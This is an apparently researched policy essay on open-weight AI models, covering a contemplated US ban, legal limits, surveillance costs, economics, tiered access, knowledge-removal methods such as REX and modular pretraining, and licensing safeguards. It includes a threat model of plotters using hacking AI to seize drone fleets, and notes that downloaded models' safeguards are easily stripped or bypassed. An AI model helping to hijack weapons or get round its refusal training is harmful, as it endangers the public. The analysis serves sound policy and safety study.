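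After Kimi K3 appeared, the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary spent weeks debating responses, including sanctions, the blacklist and forbidding American cloud companies to do business with the Chinese developers. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises the New York Times account, says that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against the restrictions. (Amodei has written that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open-weight models.) The administration backed off. In August it excluded open models from its voluntary testing framework, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

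The law would also have made a ban difficult. Stout points out that an Entity List designation restricts what Americans may export to a company, but does not stop them from downloading its published model. Software that anyone can freely obtain generally falls outside the export rules. The president's emergency economic powers exclude "informational materials", and courts relied on that exclusion when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

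Congress could remove this legal protection after a disaster. It passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the September 11 attacks. Executives at some of the world's largest companies defeated the ban in July. Their interests happened to match those of people who run models at home, but that might not be true next time.

### Plotters with a downloaded model

Wide release could also help someone seize a government. The Forethought researchers worry that a small group with powerful hacking AI could neutralise an army of drones and robots by disabling some and taking control of others at the decisive moment. Such a group might not need any supporters in the army.

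So far, attacks on well-protected machinery have needed a state's resources. Stuxnet, the program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, was almost certainly the work of American and Israeli agencies and had to reach computers with no internet connection. AI makes flaws easier to find, but it doesn't get a program into an isolated military network.

Open weights would help outsiders most, such as a cult or a group of exiled officers who could never get a hacking model from Anthropic. Their tools would be weaker than those of the army's defenders, who could use closed models four to seven months ahead of the best open ones. But armed forces often update equipment slowly. A flaw that the best models could find six months ago may still be unpatched in a drone fleet, and one attack may work on every drone that runs the same software.

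An army can make a takeover of its fleet much less likely by buying from several suppliers, though smaller incidents become more likely. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of breaking into any one supplier's system. If one supplier built the whole fleet, the group has a 10% chance of controlling all of it. If five suppliers each built a fifth, the group has about a 0.9% chance of controlling at least three fifths, but a 41% chance of breaking into at least one system. This assumes that the five systems fail independently, which they would not if they shared an operating system.

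Keeping the weights closed would shut out the cult and the exiles but leave the most dangerous plotters with better tools than anyone else. People who seize power usually come from inside the government or the armed forces, and in future they might come from inside an AI company. These insiders would have the newest models whether or not anybody published older ones. Releasing the weights probably makes outsiders more likely to attempt sabotage and slightly reduces the insiders' advantage. In 2026 the insiders look like the greater danger, because few armies yet depend on robots that an outsider could hijack. That could change quickly if armies bought autonomous weapons faster than they secured them.

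### Dictators, large companies and their machines

Authoritarian governments can download free models too, and AI has already helped one of them control its population. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched Chinese local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems with records of protests. Local police bought more systems after unrest, and the purchases seem to have reduced later protests. Good weather normally brings more people out to protest, but it had less effect in places that had already bought more of the technology. Companies that won police contracts also went on to produce more new software, for private customers as well as the state, so repression and innovation reinforced each other.

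The same four economists found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of unrest. This is good evidence that AI can strengthen dictators, but these governments bought finished products from contractors and didn't need open weights.

Language models give dictatorships a new ability to read what everyone writes. If ten million people each write 2,000 words a day, or about 2,700 tokens, a security ministry could have a model read all of it for $27,000 a day, or roughly $10 million a year. That assumes a price of a dollar per million tokens, about twice the per-token cost of AISI's hacking tests with GLM-5.2. Even a poor dictatorship could afford that. The makers of a closed model might notice and refuse to provide it, but no one can cut off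 a government that has the weights.

Some people have already used open models in this way. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from a military academy, had adapted Meta's Llama to process military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited this, but Meta could not stop them. In February 2025 OpenAI closed accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with a tool that searched Western social media for protests against China. OpenAI's investigators believed the tool ran on Llama.

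China's government could manage without foreign open-weight models, since Chinese companies now publish most of the best ones. Smaller dictatorships gain more from open models, although Chinese companies would presumably sell them a hosted service anyway. Dissidents can use an open model too, for instance to translate banned news without a foreign company or the police seeing their questions. But the government can use its copies to read dissidents' messages, and dissidents have no similar way to learn what the police know. Wide release therefore probably helps existing dictatorships more than the people living under them.

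Large companies have a similar advantage because, as Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out, running a model costs money even if the file is free. Stout cites the history of Linux, a free operating system, as a reason not to fear free models. Private firms went on investing, and Linux became the foundation of Android phones and much of the cloud. But Google controls Android, and three companies own most of the cloud. Free software can spread to billions of people while the profit and control go to whoever owns what people need in order to use it.

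Governments can restrict access to chips instead of model weights. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule also restricts chip sales to data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026)). Officials had accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand. Such rules may slow the training of new models and the largest surveillance systems. They would do little to stop a ministry from reading ten million people's messages, which takes far fewer chips.

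### "Full AI communism"

Soon after Moonshot unveiled K3, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued on X that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI down, and that they deter companies from investing in it. When critics pressed him, he clarified that open models spread AI about as fast as closed ones do but slow the advance of the frontier, according to cloudmagazin (2026). In his view, a world dominated by open weights ends with the state providing AI as "digital public infrastructure", which he called "full AI communism" and "a dystopian hellscape", as Scientific American reported.

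Whether a company recovers the cost of developing a model depends on how long it can sell the model before somebody gives away an equal one. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and then earns $500 million a month in profit until a free equivalent appears. A company with a six-month lead breaks even, while one with a four-month lead loses $1 billion and may not try again. Closed laboratories had leads of roughly this length in 2026, so the worry is reasonable.

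But profits can continue after the free model arrives, because customers still have to pay somebody to run it and many will stay with a service they know. If the company in the example kept a fifth of its monthly profit for another year, it would earn another $1.2 billion, and a four-month lead would be enough. Investors evidently expected something like this, since they valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, sixteen months after DeepSeek-R1 showed how close a free model could come.

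Lambert, who favours open models, agrees with Ball that they reduce profits and slow investment, though not enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He considers the slowdown good for society, because it gives people more time to deal with new abilities and leaves less power with a few laboratories. He thinks Ball was wrong to use the word communism. Stout argues that the state doesn't need to supply a good that everyone can copy, since private companies and volunteers supply Linux. He adds that Ball can't claim both that the frontier is valuable and that free models will destroy the incentive to reach it. But both claims can be true, because a new model can be very valuable to its users and still not earn back its development cost if rivals can copy it within weeks.

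Linux is also an imperfect comparison, since thousands of programmers can improve it a little at a time, and nobody can yet train a frontier model that way. If private investment did disappear, the next models would have to come from a government, or from companies that had another reason to give them away. The week Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI. Stout doubts that a company could give models away to ruin its rivals and raise prices later, because the old weights would remain free. But the company could keep its next model private, as Meta and Alibaba have done with some of theirs. Countries that had lost their own laboratories would then depend on the developers that remained.

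A government can fund AI without controlling the people who use it. The American military built the satellite navigation system GPS and, because it operated the satellites, was able to deliberately make the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. If a government offered AI only as a service, it could similarly weaken or withdraw it, and could record every question. If it paid for a model and published the weights, people could keep their copies whatever it decided later, although they would still rely on it for the next model.

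Ball's employer would gain from having fewer free competitors, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't refute it. So far, governments have gained influence over AI mainly through the closed laboratories that he expects free models to ruin. Anthropic agreed to show the government its models early because officials could shut down its main product, while people who owned downloaded copies had no need to negotiate.

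## Are there ways to spread control of AI without releasing every capability to everyone?

In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), the computer scientists Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez argue that the dispute over open weights need not be a choice between giving powerful models to everyone, criminals included, and leaving them with a few companies. They say governments shouldn't rely only on the companies with the best evidence about safety, because those companies would gain from rules that kept competitors out. But they don't think open weights are enough, because nobody can yet give a published model safeguards that users can't remove, and publishing only weaker models would leave the strongest with the same few companies.

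Several arrangements fall between full release and control by a few gatekeepers. Each gives some people the power to refuse others and keeps some but not all of the protections people hoped to get from ownership (independence, withholding, force and voice).

### Testing every capable model before release

In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei proposes mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model reliably does what people intend). Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks test results should settle whether open models are more dangerous.

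Whoever ran the tests would have power over developers, and indirectly over everyone waiting for a model. The statement does not specify who would run them or what would happen to a model that failed. Owners of a model that passed would be as independent as they are now, because nobody could take the model file back. But they would largely give up the ability to use AI to fight, since the tests look for abilities that would help with that.

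The same tests would affect open and closed models differently. A closed developer can block dangerous requests on its own servers, but users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so a tester has to judge what it can do without them. An open model could therefore fail a test that an equally capable closed model passes. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) says the company just wants to ban everything that makes those models good, and notes that it has never released one.

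Opposite results for an open and a closed model could still be fair, because the open one is easier to misuse. But a fixed limit would eventually stop open models from improving while closed ones continued behind their safeguards, so the limit would have to rise as defences improved. That is realistic for hacking, where people can repair the flaws a new model finds, but defences in biology improve much more slowly.

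Amodei says that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks some co-operation is possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI. The signs from Beijing are mixed. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions on AI, including open-weight models. But *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (Webster, 2026) notes that people have predicted such a crackdown since January 2025 and the releases have continued. If the United States alone tested models, American open releases would slow and owners would depend even more on Chinese publishers.

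### Different access for different risks

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes several levels of access instead of a single pass-or-fail test. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was useful to science, only approved researchers could download it, much as the medical database UK Biobank vets the scientists who use it. Other people could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights. If even these limits were not safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

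Government AI safety institutes would develop the tests and thresholds, with help from outside scientists and perhaps security agencies with classified evidence. Each company now decides for itself. In 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general ability. General scores are a poor guide to biological risk, as Özcan and colleagues admit, but neither company had to justify its decision to a public body.

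Under this scheme, households would keep the independence that ordinary models give them but lose access to the most capable ones. Universities, and perhaps newspapers and legislatures, could still study those models and argue about them in public, which would preserve some political voice. The scheme could also reduce a conflict over training data. Investigators need the data to search a model for hidden loyalties, but Özcan and colleagues warn that publishing it along with the weights makes a model easier to retrain for harm. Developers could give the data to approved auditors and only the weights to everyone else.

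Models shared through restricted downloads are easy to leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later. Suppose each approved institution has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking a model in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is about 5% with 50 institutions and 63% with 1,000. Sandboxes avoid this problem, but their users depend on an operator that can shut them out.

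Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of public access. They think withholding those models may be the safest course. It would also leave the most powerful systems entirely with their developers and whichever officials supervised them.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

A developer can also release everything after a delay. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, releasing them on 28 August 2026, two weeks after announcing the model. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

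Z.ai decided who could use the model during the two-week delay, and then owners got the whole model. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for as long as they want to use the companies' best hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai's control was temporary, so it threatened people's independence less.

The delay seems to have done little for safety. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Anyone running their own copy can leave out the screening and monitoring, so only the training goes with the weights. Fasano and colleagues found the remaining safeguards easy to bypass. By early September, Z.ai's page for the model showed 37 compressed versions and about 410,000 downloads, though one user can account for many downloads.

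Two weeks is also a short time for repairs. Suppose defenders know about a set of flaws and fix a tenth of those remaining each week. They will have fixed 19% after two weeks and 83% after 17 weeks, which is roughly the head start that Anthropic gave its partners with Mythos Preview. A longer delay would help much more, though a competitor could publish a similar model in the meantime. Delay is less useful in biology, because a few months are not long enough to protect most people from a new disease.

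### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Developers could avoid some of these compromises if they could remove a model's dangerous knowledge and publish the rest. They can already leave dangerous texts out of the training data. But Anthropic calls this a blunt instrument, because a developer that also wanted a version for vetted virologists would have to train a second model. The AI researcher Biderman told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that most academic and nonprofit groups cannot afford this kind of work.

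*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with small extra blocks of weights, each reserved for a sensitive subject such as virology. Training on virology papers always changes the virology block but changes the main weights only about half the time. Ordinary text always changes the main weights. Knowledge of virology therefore collects mainly in its own block, which the developer can switch off or delete.

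The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million weights, using blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a block worked about as well as never training the model on texts about that subject, and the model's other abilities declined little. They needed one training run instead of five to get versions with five different sets of abilities.

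The removable-block method also tolerates imperfect labels, which matters because nobody can label every dangerous document on the internet. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, a model trained without the labelled sensitive texts still learned those subjects as well as a normal model does after 85% of its training. A model with removable blocks learned them only as well as a normal model does after 60% of its training.

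The largest model in these tests had 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. Removal worked better in larger models. But the simulated attackers retrained the models on only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data would recover some of the removed knowledge. According to an online summary of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the work is preliminary and Anthropic has not used it in its production models.

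*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method for removing dangerous knowledge from some existing models. It is designed for mixture-of-experts models, which include GLM-5.3. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each word fragment. REX adds eight experts to every layer, copied from those the router picks unusually often for dangerous texts. Further training moves the dangerous knowledge into the new experts, and the developer then removes them and cleans up what remains.

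The table compares REX with RMU, an older method meant to scramble dangerous knowledge without removing any part of the model. The scores are from a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Original score | REX, after removal | REX, after more training | RMU, after removal | RMU, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
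| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

These results are promising, but they don't show that REX would stop a determined attacker. Jin and colleagues did the additional training with the new experts attached and then removed them, as a developer would before release. An attacker would retrain the public version, which lacks those experts. The training data also left out the life sciences, while an attacker could use biology papers. REX also lowered Qwen3.5's score on a general knowledge test from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly in biology and health subjects.

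Hacking may be harder to separate than biology. GLM-5.3's extra skill came from practice at programming and security tasks, not from a new collection of texts. Roland and colleagues do not know how that kind of training would affect their separate blocks.

If these methods worked, households could own a strong general assistant, which would preserve their independence and political voice. The developer would keep the removed part and decide who received it. The Forethought researchers want something close to this, with general skills for the public and weapons research for a few supervised bodies. But a government could also order developers to remove other subjects, such as a massacre it wanted people to forget, and a method that needed few resources would make it easier to do this thoroughly.

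### Independent institutions and public computers

Asawa and Gonzalez want new nonprofit institutions that do their own frontier research, so that lawmakers don't have to depend on AI companies for expertise. Governments, industry and philanthropists would fund these institutions permanently. The institutions might study the inside of a company's model under agreed rules. Companies now decide which outsiders get access, what they may examine and when the access ends. Asawa and Gonzalez compare their proposal with medicine, where drug companies develop the products but regulators and outside researchers help decide whether they are safe.

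Such institutions would mainly strengthen political voice. If several had access to the same model, a company could not rely on one friendly reviewer, and a legislature could hear more than one opinion. Ordinary people would gain no independence, because they would still rent their AI. The institutions could also come to depend on their funders. Asawa and Gonzalez point out that the frontier laboratories began with similar aims but changed when they needed much more money. An endowment paid at the start would protect an institution better than yearly grants, which politicians can cut, as they did Alaska's dividend.

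Public computers could help people who have a model but cannot afford to run it. The University of Bristol's Isambard-AI, a publicly funded machine that opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. About 15 of them could hold a compressed copy of Kimi K3, so the machine could run about 360 copies, each serving many people. Users would not depend on cloud companies, but a government that controlled the machine could deny its critics access. Machines run by separate universities, cities and libraries would be safer. However, none of these machines would give citizens anything they could withhold from the government as leverage.

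Institutions can also build models together. In 2022 more than 1,000 researchers worked on BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights that they trained on a French public supercomputer. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, a model whose largest version has 70 billion weights, along with the means to reproduce its training.

These models were far from the frontier, but public machines are now big enough to do better. With its chips running at a third of their top speed, Isambard-AI could in about five weeks do as much computation as Epoch estimates went into training Kimi K2.5. The partners would also need good data, skilled staff and a lot of computing time for experiments. But a few universities could probably still produce useful open models if companies stopped publishing them. They could not easily share a dangerous model, because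 each partner with a copy would add to the risk of a leak.

### Rights for people who rent their AI

Laws could give people who rely on closed models some protection without giving them ownership. They could require a company to notify customers before changing or withdrawing a service, explain why it closed an account, and let customers appeal to someone independent. They could also give customers the right to take their data to a competitor. The European Union already gives social media users some rights to explanations and appeals, and its Data Act helps customers switch between cloud providers.

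A right to notice would have covered Anthropic's policy of quietly worsening some answers. It would have done little in June 2026, when the government's order took effect at once, so customers would also need a quick way to challenge official orders in court. Moving data also has limits, because customers can take records and examples to another company but not the closed model that their old provider adapted for them. Microsoft and the other signatories of July's letter use this point to argue for open weights, which let a business keep what its model has learned.

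On Pettit's account of liberty, these rights would leave customers less dominated than if they depended on a company's goodwill. Customers who can leave easily can also withhold their money. But the rights work only if courts enforce them and customers have another supplier to move to, which open-weight models help provide.

### Could a government enforce a ban?

Tests and tiers would need some way to stop people from publishing or using a model that failed. *Where the Weight Lies* (Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and John Speed Meyers, Lawfare, November 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and what it would mean for countries that want control of their own technology. Whether a ban can work depends a good deal on whom it is meant to stop.

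Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban on models that fail safety tests would be enforceable, because people get the weights from platforms such as Hugging Face and run the large models on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. It compares the ban to gun laws, which governments find worthwhile even though they are imperfect. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks controls can work at the right chokepoints, though developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them.

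But a ban would mostly stop people who obey the law. Amodei makes this argument against banning American businesses from using Chinese models, since criminals are unlikely to be running legitimate businesses. Criminals could use foreign servers or copies they already had. Patrick Cornelißen (2026), on the German site KIberblick, puts the minimum size of GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. A ban might still deter careless amateurs.

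A ban on publishing a model's weights would work best if it came before release and applied to a developer within the government's reach. American rules have not gone that far. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration moved to withdraw the rule that May, as *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts. An article in Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed once people around the world are adapting open models.

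### The gatekeeper problem

The main objection to tests, tiers and bans is that whoever runs them becomes a gatekeeper. Officials could fail a model because its developer had offended the president, or set a standard that only the largest companies could afford to meet. Stout sees the fight as partly over who decides when copying a model becomes a security threat. The blog post *Responsibility follows control*, which supports open weights, likewise says the disagreement is about when a risk justifies restricting a release, and whether restrictions would make people safer or mainly strengthen the largest laboratories.

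According to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, the Chinese government is moving towards releasing basic models freely, reviewing frontier models for security, and restricting the most sensitive ones to domestic use. This resembles the Centre for Future Generations' scheme, but it would serve the state's security and economic goals, and foreign owners would have no say in it.

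The best reply is that developers already act as gatekeepers, deciding in private what to publish and whom to serve. A public gatekeeper could have less freedom than they do if the law limited it properly. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include the protections that American law gives to speech. For example, in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and prove that a film was unprotected, instead of leaving the exhibitor to sue.

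For AI, this would mean that the government publishes its standard before testing, gives written reasons for refusals, and lets a developer release its model if the government misses a short deadline. Congress could also limit the tests to a few abilities, such as helping a beginner make a contagious disease. A corrupt official could then delay a virology model but would have no power over a general assistant. If developers learned to remove dangerous knowledge reliably, the official could withhold only that knowledge.

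Using several testers would also help. Suppose three independent testers each make the wrong decision 10% of the time, either failing a safe model or passing a dangerous one. If the majority decides, the error rate falls to 2.8%. The benefit would disappear if all three depended on the same ministry for money or the same company for information, which is a good reason to fund the independent institutions that Asawa and Gonzalez want.

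These limits work only where judges can overrule the government. Chinese developers cannot expect a court to overrule the Communist Party, so a published standard would protect them much less. Users in other countries would get only the models Beijing allowed the developers to release.
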